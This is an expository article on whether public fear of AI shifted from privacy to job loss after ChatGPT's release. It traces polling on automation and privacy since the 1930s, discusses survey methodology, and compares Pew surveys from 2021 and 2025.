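# Job loss and privacy as public fears about AI, before and after the release of ChatGPT

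## The claim about privacy, jobs and ChatGPT, and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do things that used to need a human mind, such as recognising a face, steering a car or writing a letter. Two fears recur in public discussion of AI. Automation anxiety is the fear that machines will take people's work, an outcome economists call technological unemployment. Privacy concern is the fear that somebody will collect, expose or steal personal information, or use it to watch people.

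According to a common claim, people who worried about AI worried mainly about privacy until ChatGPT was released, and have worried mainly about jobs since. The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed messages in fluent prose, on 30 November 2022. The part of the claim about jobs had caught on by 2023, when *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) described a narrative in the mainstream media that people feared AI would take their jobs.

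The story makes three separate claims:

1. Before the release, privacy was the public's first worry about AI.
2. After the release, job loss was.
3. The release caused the switch.

If job loss was already a bigger fear than privacy in 2018, it could be the bigger fear today without any switch having happened. Privacy could also have been the bigger fear in 2018 and still be so now. Or the order could have changed for reasons that have little to do with ChatGPT.

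Causation is the hardest of these to establish, because so much else happened at about the same time. Miyazaki and colleagues list three programs that generate images from typed descriptions, Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, as coming out between March and August 2022. OpenAI's stronger model GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Comparing a poll from 2021 with one from 2024 can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of these other releases, layoffs or three years of headlines. Better evidence would come from asking similar people the same question shortly before and shortly after ChatGPT's release, ideally with some sign that those who had used it changed their answers more than those who had not.

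The two fears also overlap, most plainly at work. *AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022) discusses a November 2021 survey by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, which asked whether companies should use face recognition to track employees' attendance automatically. An employee who dislikes the idea may object to being watched, or may fear that the records could be used to justify dismissal. A call-centre worker whose employer records her calls and uses them to train the software that will replace her has a complaint about both privacy and her job. A researcher who has to classify that complaint as one or the other will leave out part of it.

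### What "AI" meant before late 2022

For most people AI was something they had heard about. For *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2020) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019 and asked them to describe AI in their own words. They often described computers or robots that think for themselves, learn or do human tasks. One Australian could think only of chess programs, but supposed that technology companies must be using AI somehow. When asked where they had learned about AI, 45% mentioned social media, 40% mentioned films or television shows, and only 13% mentioned their own experience with a product that used AI.

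Many more than 13% had such products but didn't call them AI. *General attitudes toward AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports a 2018 survey that showed Americans a list of ten technologies, all of which used AI, and asked which ones did. Majorities picked virtual assistants, smart speakers, driverless cars, social robots and autonomous drones. Most people left out Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging, and the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon. One possible explanation is the "AI effect", in which people stop thinking of a use of AI as AI once it becomes commonplace. The researchers also gave other possible explanations, such as that people may have hurried through the list or never known how these services work.

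Pollsters' own ideas of AI also shaped what they asked. For their survey of November 2021, Rainie and colleagues chose to study three applications in depth: face recognition by the police, the algorithms social media companies use to look for false information, and driverless cars. A year later Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023), in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, tested whether Americans could spot AI in fitness trackers, shopping recommendations, music playlists, customer service chatbots, face-recognising security cameras and spam filters. At least half of respondents got each one right. This test was easier than the one in 2018, because respondents picked one answer from four instead of ticking items on a long list, so the better results don't necessarily show that awareness had grown. Pew ran the survey from 12 to 18 December 2022, after the release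 of ChatGPT, but its examples belong to the period before.

The machines people picture when they hear "AI" affect which harms they think of. Facial recognition cameras, smart speakers and shops that track purchases all use personal data, so people who think of them when a pollster mentions AI will readily think of privacy. Robots and driverless cars more naturally bring to mind job losses among factory workers and drivers. What people knew of AI before late 2022 could therefore prompt either fear, and nobody can tell from the technology alone which came first.

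### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" to collect feedback from users, and warned that it sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), the launch was so quiet that many employees didn't notice it. Some who did know bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users within five days.

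ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December 2022, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023). UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, as Hu (2023) reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. TikTok took about nine months to reach that number, and Instagram took two and a half years. The early ChatGPT figures are outside estimates. OpenAI's own count passed one billion active users by July 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

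The technology behind ChatGPT was less new than its reception suggests. OpenAI had built it on a model that finished training in early 2022, and GPT-3, an earlier model in the series, dated from 2020. But with ChatGPT, anyone with a web browser could now type a sentence and get back an essay, a poem or computer code. Miyazaki and colleagues stress that this gave people outside the computer industry first-hand experience of AI. Many of those people write as part of their work, so the experience might have made them think about their jobs. A chatbot is also a privacy problem, because people type in details of their illnesses and quarrels, as well as their employers' documents.

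Descriptions of AI from after the release differ from earlier ones. Americans who defined AI for *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) favoured the verbs "learning", "answering" and "creating". In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 12,000 metaphors from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 by asking them to complete the phrase "AI is like". Some compared AI to tools or libraries, others to teachers, friends or thieves, and the metaphors became markedly more human over those months.

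ChatGPT could therefore have changed the ranking of worries in two ways. People might have come to see a given technology as a bigger threat to jobs than they had thought. Or they might have kept their opinions of each technology but started picturing a different one when they heard the word "AI", such as a chatbot instead of a camera. Both would be effects of the release and would look the same in a poll, but only in the first case would people have become more afraid of a particular technology.

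### Four things that polls call "concern"

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what people think about AI from how they feel about it and what they do about it. The review draws on a database of 189 public opinion studies, in which 88% of the questions are about knowledge and beliefs and only 4% are about emotions. Most of the evidence on public fear of AI therefore comes from questions that are not strictly about fear.

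Under the word "concern", polls measure at least four things.

**Salience** is how readily a worry comes to mind. Pollsters measure it by asking an open question and counting what people mention without prompting. For example, Kelley and colleagues asked people what feelings or emotions came to mind in response to the phrase "Artificial Intelligence".

**Intensity** is how worried people say they are about a harm the pollster names, usually on a scale from "not at all" to "very".

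**Expectation** is whether people think the harm will happen. Kelley and colleagues also asked whether AI would mean more jobs lost or more jobs created, and more privacy or less. A retired banker can be certain that banks will cut clerks' jobs without worrying about it. Some surveys separate the two, such as one by the Centre for the Governance of AI that asked people how likely each of a set of global risks was, and then how bad it would be.

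**Personal risk** is whether people expect the harm to reach them. Worry about this is personal worry, as distinct from societal worry, which is about people in general. The survey behind *Public Attitudes on AI* (2022) had separate questions about the risk AI posed to respondents themselves, to most Americans and to democratic society.

Whether jobs or privacy ranks higher can depend on how the question is asked. In an invented example, a pollster asks 100 people what worries them most about AI and accepts one answer from each. Thirty-five say jobs, 15 say privacy, and the other 50 say killer robots, fake videos or nothing. The pollster then asks the same people how concerned they are about jobs and about privacy. The 35 who said jobs and 10 of the others are very concerned about jobs, for a total of 45. The 15 who said privacy are very concerned about privacy, as are 25 of those who said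 jobs and 20 of the remaining 50, for a total of 60.

Nobody changed their mind between the two questions. Privacy is a very common second worry among these people, and a question that allows only one answer per person doesn't record second worries. Asked two more questions, 70 of the 100 say they expect AI to destroy jobs in their country, and 65 say they expect it to erode privacy there. All 100 have personal data, but 40 have no paid job to lose because they are retired, at school or at home with children.

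| What the pollster counts | Jobs | Privacy | Ranks first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names it unprompted as the main worry | 35 | 15 | Jobs |
| Is "very concerned" about it when the pollster names it | 45 | 60 | Privacy |
| Expects it to happen in the country | 70 | 65 | Jobs |
| Expects it to happen to them | 15 | 45 | Privacy |

Which worry is dominant depends on how a survey measures it, and real surveys disagree about which harm ranks first. Suppose one pollster had asked these 100 people to rate both harms in 2021, and another had asked them the open question in 2024. Comparing the two polls would suggest that the dominant worry had shifted from privacy to jobs after ChatGPT's release, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

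### How pollsters ask, and whom

When people answer a survey question in their own words, researchers sort the answers into categories, called codes. Kelley and colleagues used 92 codes for their question about feelings, including "Job loss", "AI replaces humans", "Privacy", "Surveillance", "Tracking" and "Always listening". Someone comparing worries about jobs and privacy would have to decide whether a person who wrote that robots will replace us meant at work, and whether to combine the last four codes. Reasonable people could make these decisions differently, which could change which worry ranks first.

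Answers to a closed-list question don't need to be coded, because people choose from a fixed set of harms or rate each one. But the pollster chooses the harms, so the list reminds people of some they would never have brought up, and the answers miss any that are not on it. The results also depend a good deal on whether people may pick one item, pick several or rate them all.

Polls also differ in how they recruit respondents. In a probability sample, nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Pew recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, and it lends a tablet and an internet connection to people who have neither. Even so, the response rate for the survey by Kennedy and colleagues is 4% once people who declined the original invitation or dropped out later are counted. An opt-in panel, such as YouGov's, consists of volunteers. For two polls about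 AI in August 2023, YouGov drew a random sample of people from a large government survey, picked members of its own panel who resembled them, and weighted the results by characteristics such as age and education. This corrects for a panel with too many graduates, but it probably does less to correct for volunteers being comfortable with technology, which could affect their answers about AI. Dreksler and colleagues found that only 18% of the studies in this field whose sampling method they could classify used probability samples, while 43% used online samples with no adjustment.

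The best way to test a claim about change is with a tracker, a survey that asks comparable samples the same question at intervals. The weakness of a tracker here is that people's understanding of "AI" can change even if the wording of the question doesn't. Trackers are also scarce. As of January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of none on AI attitudes in the United States, although most of the studies in their database cover US adults. Britain had several government tracking efforts, with gaps between them. The most detailed tracker was the German project MeMo:KI, which surveyed about a thousand people at a time in monthly waves between 2020 and 2024.

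## Fear of automation and fear of surveillance from the 1930s to 2018

Pollsters asked about machines and jobs, and about computers and privacy, decades before they asked about AI. Most of the early polls are American, and few covered both subjects. They show when each fear grew and what sort of machine people had in mind, but not whether Americans in 1978 feared more for their privacy or their jobs.

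### Machines and jobs up to 1966

Automation anxiety is at least two centuries old. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) starts with the Luddites, English textile artisans who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. In 1821, the economist David Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to his main book and withdrew his earlier view that machines benefit every class. *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradation Then and Now* (Shiller, 2019) retells one of Ricardo's examples, in which farmers find a better way to use horses, dismiss some of their labourers, and feed more horses with what the labourers used to eat.

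Fear of automation had appeared in American newspapers by the late 1920s, when the economy was booming. A 1927 essay in The New Republic praised unions that accepted new machines as long as pay didn't fall and employers introduced them slowly. In February 1928 the New York Times ran the headline "March of the machine makes idle hands", as History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History* recounts. Only about 4% of American workers were unemployed at the time.

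The British economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the phrase "technological unemployment" in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He meant unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it would be temporary, and expected that in a hundred years people would be four to eight times as rich and might work fifteen hours a week.

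During the Great Depression, people blamed machines for unemployment. Albert Einstein did so in 1931, according to Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of new technology. At a congressional hearing recorded in *Unemployment in the United States*, a witness said that 100 machines in the shoe industry took the place of 25,000 men. A committee member asked whether employers could hold back such devices until the displaced men could find other work. Business began to recover in 1933, but employment lagged behind production. Fledderus and Van Kleek later wrote that the phrase "technological unemployment" became more and more common in those years.

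No poll can show how the crash of 1929 changed these fears, because national polling started too late; Gallup began in October 1935. Gallup's *Gloomy Outlook During the Great Depression* (2019) reports that in 1936, 67% of Americans expected another depression and 83% thought the country would never do away with poverty. These results don't measure how much people blamed machines. After 1940, job loss to machines largely dropped out of public debate. Econlib's notes on Amy Sue Bix's history of the American argument over it attribute this to the war, which made productivity a priority, and to the new suburban middle class of the 1950s.

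The fear returned with electronic machines and a recession. In February 1961, when nearly 7% of American workers were unemployed, TIME magazine ran a story on "The Automation Jobless", which Autor quotes. In March 1964 a group of academics and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers and automatic machines would soon be able to produce almost without limit with little human labour, and proposed that the government guarantee everyone an income. Robert Theobald, who signed the memorandum, had proposed a guaranteed income in a book the year before. Shiller writes that Theobald was briefly better known than the economists Kenneth Arrow and Paul Samuelson but is now almost forgotten.

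Congress and President Johnson set up a national commission on automation, which reported in 1966. Its members concluded that machines would put some people out of their jobs, but that overall unemployment depended on whether economic demand grew fast enough. They still recommended a minimum income and public jobs for people who could find no other work.

Workers seem to have been less worried about automation than the people who wrote memoranda about them. In 1965 the polling firm Louis Harris & Associates asked Americans whether they felt threatened by automation at work. According to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, only 8% said yes, and more than three in four said it wouldn't make a difference.

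### Why the fear keeps returning

*The history of technological anxiety and the future of economic growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) traces three worries among economists since the late eighteenth century. One is that machines will replace workers. Another is that technology dehumanises people, a worry that was about degrading factory work during the Industrial Revolution and is now about having no work at all. The third, oddly given the first, is that the great age of invention is over. Mokyr and colleagues point out that living standards rose and that most predictions of calamity failed, but this describes the long run. A handloom weaver who lost his trade in 1820 gained little from the higher wages of 1870, so each generation can have good reason to be afraid even if the economists are right that later generations will be better off.

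Autor is more concerned with why the predictions fail. Machines take over some tasks, but they also make the remaining tasks more valuable, and by lowering costs they can increase demand for the whole product. His best-known example is the cash machine. The number of cash machines in the United States roughly quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, yet the number of bank tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers spent more of their time selling loans and cards. Autor thinks journalists and even experts overstate how far machines replace people because they overlook these other effects. Reporters can interview tellers who were dismissed, but it is harder to identify those who have jobs because cash machines led banks to open more branches, since the tellers themselves don't know it.

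Shiller treats the fear as a story that spreads like a disease. It grows while people pass it on faster than others forget it, then fades, and may return later in an altered form. This could explain why the alarm of 1928 came before the slump. The theory is hard to test because nobody measures how contagious a story is before it spreads, and almost any rise and fall in the story's popularity would fit.

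### The 47% estimate and the surveys on robots

In 1982, with American unemployment near 10%, the Opinion Research Corporation found that 68% would resist more automation in their workplaces. It also found that 54% thought employment would fall in the long run if companies used more robots, according to a Giving Compass summary of old polls. In 2008, only 16% of full-time workers aged 25 to 62 who used a computer at work had heard of computers or other automation replacing jobs at their workplace in the previous three years, according to Marist Poll.

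The next wave of alarm came with a number. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published *The Future of Employment*, in which they classed 47% of American jobs as at high risk of computerisation. They reached the figure in three steps:

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computers could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations.
2. They trained a statistical model to predict those judgments from nine features of the work, such as how much manual dexterity, originality or persuasion it needs.
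3. They used the model to give each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable, and added up the jobs in occupations that scored above 70%.

Frey and Osborne estimated what machines might technically be able to do, perhaps within a decade or two, not how many jobs would disappear. Forecasting job losses would have required estimating whether a machine would be cheaper than a worker, whether the law would allow its use, and how many new jobs would appear. They also treated everyone in an occupation alike. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) instead looked at the tasks that individual workers said they did, and estimated that 9% of jobs across 21 rich countries were automatable.

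Others repeated the number without these qualifications. In the foreword to their first survey on AI, Northeastern University and Gallup wrote that up to half of all American jobs, by some forecasts, "will disappear within the next 20 years". If they were referring to Frey and Osborne's estimate, they presented a possibility as a prediction.

Many Europeans already believed that robots take people's jobs before the 47% estimate came out. In 2012, 70% of respondents to the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular survey of people in every member state, agreed that robots "steal people's jobs". The share was 70% again in 2014 and 72% in 2017, when the question covered "robots and artificial intelligence". Over the same years, the share with a positive view of these machines fell from 70% to 64% and then 61%. "Steal" is a loaded word, and people tend to agree with statements that an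 interviewer reads out, so the share who agreed is probably too high. Its stability is more informative, although the change in wording in 2017 makes that comparison imperfect too.

Smith and Anderson's *Automation in Everyday Life* (2017), written for Pew, was the fullest American survey. It described four scenarios: driverless cars, robot carers for old people, software that picks job candidates with no human involved, and a future in which robots and computers do many of the jobs people do now. According to Benton's *Automation in Everyday Life*, a summary of the report, 72% were worried about the last scenario and 33% were enthusiastic, so some people were both. If that future arrived, 85% would want to limit machines mainly to dangerous or unhealthy work.

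Fortune (2017) presented the other main finding as a contrast, reporting that 77% of Americans thought robots would take over many jobs but only 30% thought robots would take theirs. This slightly overstates the contrast, because Pew Research Center (2017) had asked how realistic the scenario was, and people can think something realistic without expecting it. A Gallup survey from the same year, which Giving Compass also reports, found a similar pattern. In that survey, 13% thought technology was likely to eliminate their own job within five years, and 26% within 20 years.

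By then pollsters were also asking about AI by name. Inquirer Technology's *Artificial intelligence sparks hope, fear shows US poll* (2018) describes a Gallup survey in which 73% of Americans expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, almost five years before the release of ChatGPT. In the same survey 79% said AI had had a positive effect, so many of those who expected a net loss of jobs must also have thought its effect was positive.

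### Privacy from data banks to the internet

Privacy was a minor subject in the years after the Second World War. Westin (2003) recalls in *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy* that from 1945 to 1960 Americans largely trusted government and business and were comfortable with the information both collected. Alan Westin was the leading American scholar of privacy, and his account is partly a memoir, since he advised government and companies on the subject.

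Computers changed this. In 1965 a committee of social scientists proposed a National Data Center that would bring together statistical records from separate federal agencies for researchers to combine. In congressional hearings the next year, critics warned that the government would end up with a file on every citizen, and the center was never built. Westin's 1967 book *Privacy and Freedom* defined privacy as people's claim to decide what others know about them. He later wrote that a consensus formed in the 1970s that no data bank should combine the files of separate government agencies.

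No polls from before the dispute are available to show its effect on opinion. The earliest figure in the usual series is from a 1970 Harris poll, which found that one in three Americans was worried about invasions of privacy. Creative Computing's *How Much Privacy Should You Have?* (1976) reports that the most common complaint was about organisations collecting personal data, ahead of eavesdropping on telephone calls.

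The public then learned that President Nixon's aides had covered up a burglary of his opponents' offices, in the Watergate scandal, and that the FBI and CIA had spied on Americans. Westin thinks these scandals made it politically possible to pass the Privacy Act of 1974, which lets people see and correct the records that federal agencies keep on them. He puts concern about threats to personal privacy at 34% in 1970, and it had reached 64% by 1978.

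In 1986 the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, collected further Harris poll results. The share of Americans who thought computers were a threat to privacy was 38% in 1974, 41% in 1977, 54% in December 1978 and 51% in 1983. The share who were "very concerned" about threats to their privacy rose from 25% in January 1978 to 48% in 1983, when 77% were at least "somewhat concerned".

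The two fears overlapped in offices. In the 1980s, employers used the new computer terminals to monitor typists and customer service staff, and unions complained of "electronic sweatshops". Westin reports that most of the public accepted monitoring if it was reasonable. In a 1993 survey, fewer than 20% of private-sector employees felt that their employer was violating the privacy rights the pollsters listed.

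People were more worried about companies they bought things from. By 1995, 84% were concerned about threats to their privacy, and 80% agreed that consumers had lost all control over how companies used their information. In 1999 a poll for the Wall Street Journal and NBC News asked what people feared most about the coming century. Loss of privacy came first with 29%, and nothing else got more than 23%, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Public Attitudes about the Privacy of Information*. This is the best evidence that privacy once topped a general list of worries, but the list was about the future of the world and had little to do with AI.

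The Harris-Westin surveys also sorted people into three groups: "fundamentalists", who wanted strict laws; "pragmatists", who weighed the benefits of giving up data against the risks; and the "unconcerned". Between 1999 and late 2001, the unconcerned fell from 22% to 8%. Westin gives three reasons for the drop. Congress had moved to let banks and insurers merge, which would combine their customers' records. Health records were becoming electronic. And people who used the internet didn't trust it with their information.

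Companies with an interest in the results, including the insurer Sentry in 1978 and a telephone company in 1983, paid for some of these surveys. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but Gandy (2003) argues that simply asking a question can lend legitimacy to a policy politicians might otherwise have ignored, and a question about how to "balance" privacy against other goods starts from the assumption that privacy should sometimes give way.

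### Snowden and Cambridge Analytica

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. In a Pew and Washington Post poll taken within days of the first reports, 56% called tracking phone records an acceptable way to investigate terrorism, and 41% called it unacceptable. HuffPost's *Polling About Privacy* reports that the 27% who followed the story very closely were the most critical, though people who already disliked surveillance may have been more likely to follow it.

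Newspapers had already reported in 2006 that the NSA was collecting phone records. In a poll that May, archived by PollingReport, 49% thought the collection was more likely to help catch terrorists and 40% thought it was more likely to hurt law-abiding people. The poll questions in 2006 and 2013 were too different to measure any change in opinion.

Since 2004, Pew had repeatedly asked whether anti-terrorism policy had gone too far in restricting civil liberties or not far enough in protecting the country. In October 2010, 32% said too far and 47% said not far enough. In July 2013 the figures were 47% and 35%, the first time that more people had said too far than not far enough. By December 2015, after terrorist attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, only 28% said too far and 56% said not far enough. Snowden's leaks probably caused much of the 2013 shift, which lasted less than three years.

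Worry about personal data was still widespread, however. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Attitudes About Privacy, Security and Surveillance* (2015) reports strong views on the importance of controlling one's own information, contrary to the idea that people don't care about privacy in the digital age. People can approve of the surveillance of suspected terrorists and still want control over their own emails.

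In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. In a Gallup poll that April, 43% of Facebook users said they were "very concerned" about invasion of privacy on the site, up from 30% in 2011, though other events at Facebook in those seven years may also have contributed to the rise. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, found that the share of Facebook users who thought the company was committed to protecting their privacy fell from 79% in 2017 to 28% in April 2018.

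Later in 2018, Pew found that 54% of Facebook users had changed their privacy settings in the previous 12 months, 42% had taken a break of several weeks or more, and 26% had deleted the app from their phone. Yet 68% of American adults used Facebook in January 2018, before the scandal, and 69% did in early 2019.

### Unemployment, new machines and the fear for jobs

People have often, but not always, feared machines more when jobs were scarce. The fear was present during the Depression, subsided after 1940, and returned in the recession of 1961. The late 1920s and the polls of the 2010s don't fit this pattern.

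| Year | What pollsters asked Americans | Share | Unemployment that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1965 | Feel threatened by automation at work | 8% | 4.5% |
| 1982 | Expect more robots and automation to reduce employment | 54% | 9.7% |
| 2017 | Worry about robots and computers doing many human jobs | 72% | 4.4% |
| 2017 | Think their own job likely to go within five years because of technology | 13% | 4.4% |

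The 8% from 1965 is best compared with the 13% from 2017, because both questions were about people's own jobs. The difference is small, and the wording of the questions differs too much to be sure that the rise is real. The first three rows, read in order, suggest a much larger change, with automation anxiety rising ninefold in half a century. Marist Poll gives a roughly similar account by comparing the 8% with a recent poll in which 56% of Americans expected AI to decrease job opportunities, but that poll asked about the country rather than people's own work.

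Europe is a better test of whether the fear simply follows unemployment, because the Eurobarometer kept most of its wording. Unemployment in the European Union fell from over 10% in 2012 to under 8% in 2017, but the share of respondents who said that robots steal jobs rose by two points.

The arrival of new machines explains the fear of job loss somewhat better. The word "automation" spread with the electronic controls of the 1950s, and the surveys of the 2010s coincided with factory robots and experimental driverless cars. But the internet was also a new machine, and in the surveys of the 1990s it raised fears about privacy. General unease about science did not simply grow over time, either. In 1968, 55% of Americans thought research was changing the world too fast, and when HuffPost's *These 16 Polls Show How American Thinking Has (And Hasn't) Changed* (2018) repeated the question, 41%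 did. Some of the fall may be due to the survey method, since the 1960s interviews were face to face or by telephone and HuffPost's respondents answered online.

### Scandals, privacy and what people did

Concern about privacy grew over decades as organisations collected more data and people trusted them less, and scandals caused shorter movements on top of that trend. Concern jumped after Snowden and seems to have jumped after Cambridge Analytica, but the link to Watergate is weaker than it looks. Nixon resigned in August 1974, but the belief that computers threaten privacy rose by only three points between 1974 and 1977, and then by 13 points before the end of 1978. The number of people "very concerned" then grew by half by 1983, in a period that Westin remembers as fairly calm. The rise from 1995 to 2001 came with the spread of the internet.

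The share of Americans with high or medium distrust of institutions and technology on Westin's index also rose, from 49% in 1978 to 71% in 1995. People who scored high on distrust were also more worried about privacy. Distrust may cause the worry, or both may come from the same bad experiences.

How many people act on their worry about privacy depends on what counts as acting. Few used their new rights under the Privacy Act. The Office of Technology Assessment blamed the time it took, the difficulty of finding the right records, and the publication of the rules in official documents that hardly anyone read. Even so, agencies counted over 2 million requests for access between 1977 and the end of the decade, though some of these would have come in under older procedures anyway. In the Harris-Westin surveys, the share of people who said they had refused to give a business information they thought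 too personal or unnecessary rose from 59% in the mid-1990s to 87% by the early 2000s, but refusing such a request is much easier than leaving Facebook, where one's friends are.

*Measuring Privacy* attributes much of the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do to vague questions, which leave out who gets the information and for what purpose. A patient who tells her doctor about an illness, but would be furious if the doctor told her employer, isn't being inconsistent. A pollster who asks only whether she is "concerned about privacy" won't learn that her answer depends on who receives the information.

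People also acted on their privacy fears through politics. Congress passed the Privacy Act after Watergate, and by 2000 American states were passing hundreds of consumer privacy laws a year. *The loss of personal privacy and its consequences for social research* (Robbin, 2001) links three decades of public fear and political hostility to researchers' difficulty in getting access to government records. So while it is fair to say that Facebook users in 2018 seldom acted on their privacy fears, this does not describe voters in the 1970s well.

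### Comparing the two fears

The best-known privacy series measures how worried people were, while most of the job questions measure what people expected to happen, so Westin's 84% for privacy in 1995 and the 54% for jobs in 1982 do not show that privacy was the bigger fear. The wording also changes within the privacy series. The 1970 poll was about worry over "invasions" of privacy, the later ones were about "threats" to it, and Westin's 94% for 1999 is for concern about possible misuse of personal information.

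After September 2001, many pollsters also began asking whether people would trade privacy for safety. The National Academies' *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) describes the conflict between the two as more direct than at any time in American history. A person who ranked privacy high in 1999 and accepted phone surveillance in 2006 may have valued privacy just as much in both years.

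For both automation and surveillance, worry about society was much more common than personal experience of harm or personal worry. In 1978, 64% of Americans were concerned about threats to their privacy, but 78% said their privacy had never been improperly invaded. In 2017, most Americans worried about machines taking jobs, but most also thought their own job was safe.

People associated the two fears with different technologies. Pollsters asked about privacy in connection with government files, credit bureaus, websites and Facebook. When they asked about robots, and later about AI, they mostly asked about work, and large majorities expected job losses. Privacy may have been the main worry about technology in the years before ChatGPT, but much of that worry was about the internet.

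## What people say when asked in their own words

Pew surveys from November 2021 and June 2025 come closest to a direct comparison of people's worries about AI before and after ChatGPT. Both times, Pew asked Americans who viewed AI negatively to give their main reason in their own words, so the answers show which worries were foremost in their minds.

### Thirteen months before the release

In its November 2021 survey, reported by Rainie and colleagues, Pew described AI to 10,260 adults as computer programs that learn human tasks, such as recognising speech or pictures. It then asked whether the growing use of these programs in daily life made respondents more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew asked the 37% who were more concerned for their main reason.

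In the full results of Pew Research Center (2022), the most common concern was the loss of human jobs (19%), followed by "surveillance, hacking, digital privacy" (16%) and a lack of human connection (12%). Next were AI becoming too powerful (8%), people misusing it (8%), people relying on it too much (7%) and AI making mistakes (6%). Another 3% worried about what governments or technology companies would do with AI, and 3% distrusted AI or the people in charge of it. Unforeseen effects, loss of freedom, biased programs and weak regulation got 2% each. Another 7% gave other reasons, and 20% wrote nothing. The figures add up to 117%, so Pew must have put some answers in more than one category.

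Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* (2022) quotes a woman in her 70s who expected AI to eliminate jobs and asked what the people who lost them would do to survive. A woman in her 30s wrote that poorly regulated programs could obtain information about people without their knowledge.

Few Americans gave either answer. Pew put the follow-up question to only 37% of adults. Of those, 19% named jobs and 16% named privacy, or about 7.0% and 5.9% of all adults. These figures are minimums, because most of the other 63% were equally concerned and excited, and many of them presumably had worries too.

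However, when the same survey asked about specific uses of AI, 75% said they would be somewhat or very concerned about AI that could know people's thoughts and behaviours, but only 26% about AI that could do repetitive tasks at work. Neither item matches privacy or job loss exactly. For example, AI that does the repetitive parts of a job may not replace the rest of it. Still, a threat to privacy could alarm far more people than would mention it unprompted.

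### Whether jobs were really ahead

A three-point lead could be due to chance in who was sampled. Pew gives a margin of error of 1.6 points for all 10,260 respondents, at the 95% confidence level. For a simple random sample of that size, it would be 1.0 points. Pew's margin is larger mainly because weighting the answers makes the results less precise. They are about as precise as results from a simple random sample of 3,750 people.

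About 3,800 people got the follow-up question. If weighting reduces their number in the same proportion, they are worth about 1,390. The margin of error for the gap between two answers in one sample is

1.96 × √[(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) ÷ n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who gave each answer and n is the effective number of people. With 0.19, 0.16 and 1,390, the margin is 3.1 points, so the three-point lead just fails the test. Without the correction for weighting, the margin would be 1.9 points and the lead would pass easily.

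Jobs were probably ahead of privacy, but a tie is possible. A privacy lead of more than about a point is hard to reconcile with the figures. Because Pew rounds its percentages, jobs' actual lead in the sample could be anything from two to four points. The formula for the margin of error assumes that nobody gave both reasons. If slightly more than 1% did, the margin of error would shrink to 3.0 points.

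How the answers are sorted into categories matters more than sampling error. Pew's second category combined fear of surveillance with fear of hackers. Adding the people who worried about governments and technology companies (3%) and about loss of freedom (2%) could bring it to 21%, ahead of jobs. Removing those who were thinking only of criminals breaking into their accounts would lower it again. On any of these counts, job loss and privacy were close together at the top a year before ChatGPT came out. This doesn't fit well with the claim that privacy was people's main worry about AI and jobs took over later.

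### June 2025

In June 2025, Pew asked 5,023 adults to rate the risks of AI for society, and 57% rated them high or very high. In a random half of the sample, 1,515 people gave one of these ratings, and Pew asked them for their main reason (Pew Research Center, 2025).

The largest group of answers (27%) was about AI eroding human abilities and connections. Most of these people said that AI makes us lazy, dependent or less inclined to think. Another 18% mentioned damage to accurate information, including 11% who said it was getting hard to tell what is real. Loss of human control accounted for 17%, split about evenly between those who expected AI to take over and those who thought nobody was controlling it. Misuse, such as scams and hacking, accounted for 11%.

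Of those asked, 9% named job loss, and the same share named distrust of AI or the companies behind it. Another 3% named privacy and security, part of a broader group of 5% that also included general worries about safety. The environment and inequality were each named by 2%, and 16% gave no answer. Among all adults, the share who rated the risks high and named jobs was about 5.1%, compared with about 1.7% for privacy and 15.4% for the erosion of human abilities and connections.

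More people named job loss than privacy, by six percentage points, and the margin of error for that gap is about two points. But three times as many people named the loss of human abilities and connections as named job loss, which is evidence against the idea that job loss became the public's main worry about AI after the release of ChatGPT.

In the other half of the sample, 421 people rated AI's benefits as low, and Pew asked them for their main reason. Of these, 32% named the erosion of human abilities and connections, 7% job loss, and 1% privacy or security. The order was the same as in the first half, although the group was small and the question was about benefits.

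### Why the two surveys are not a trend

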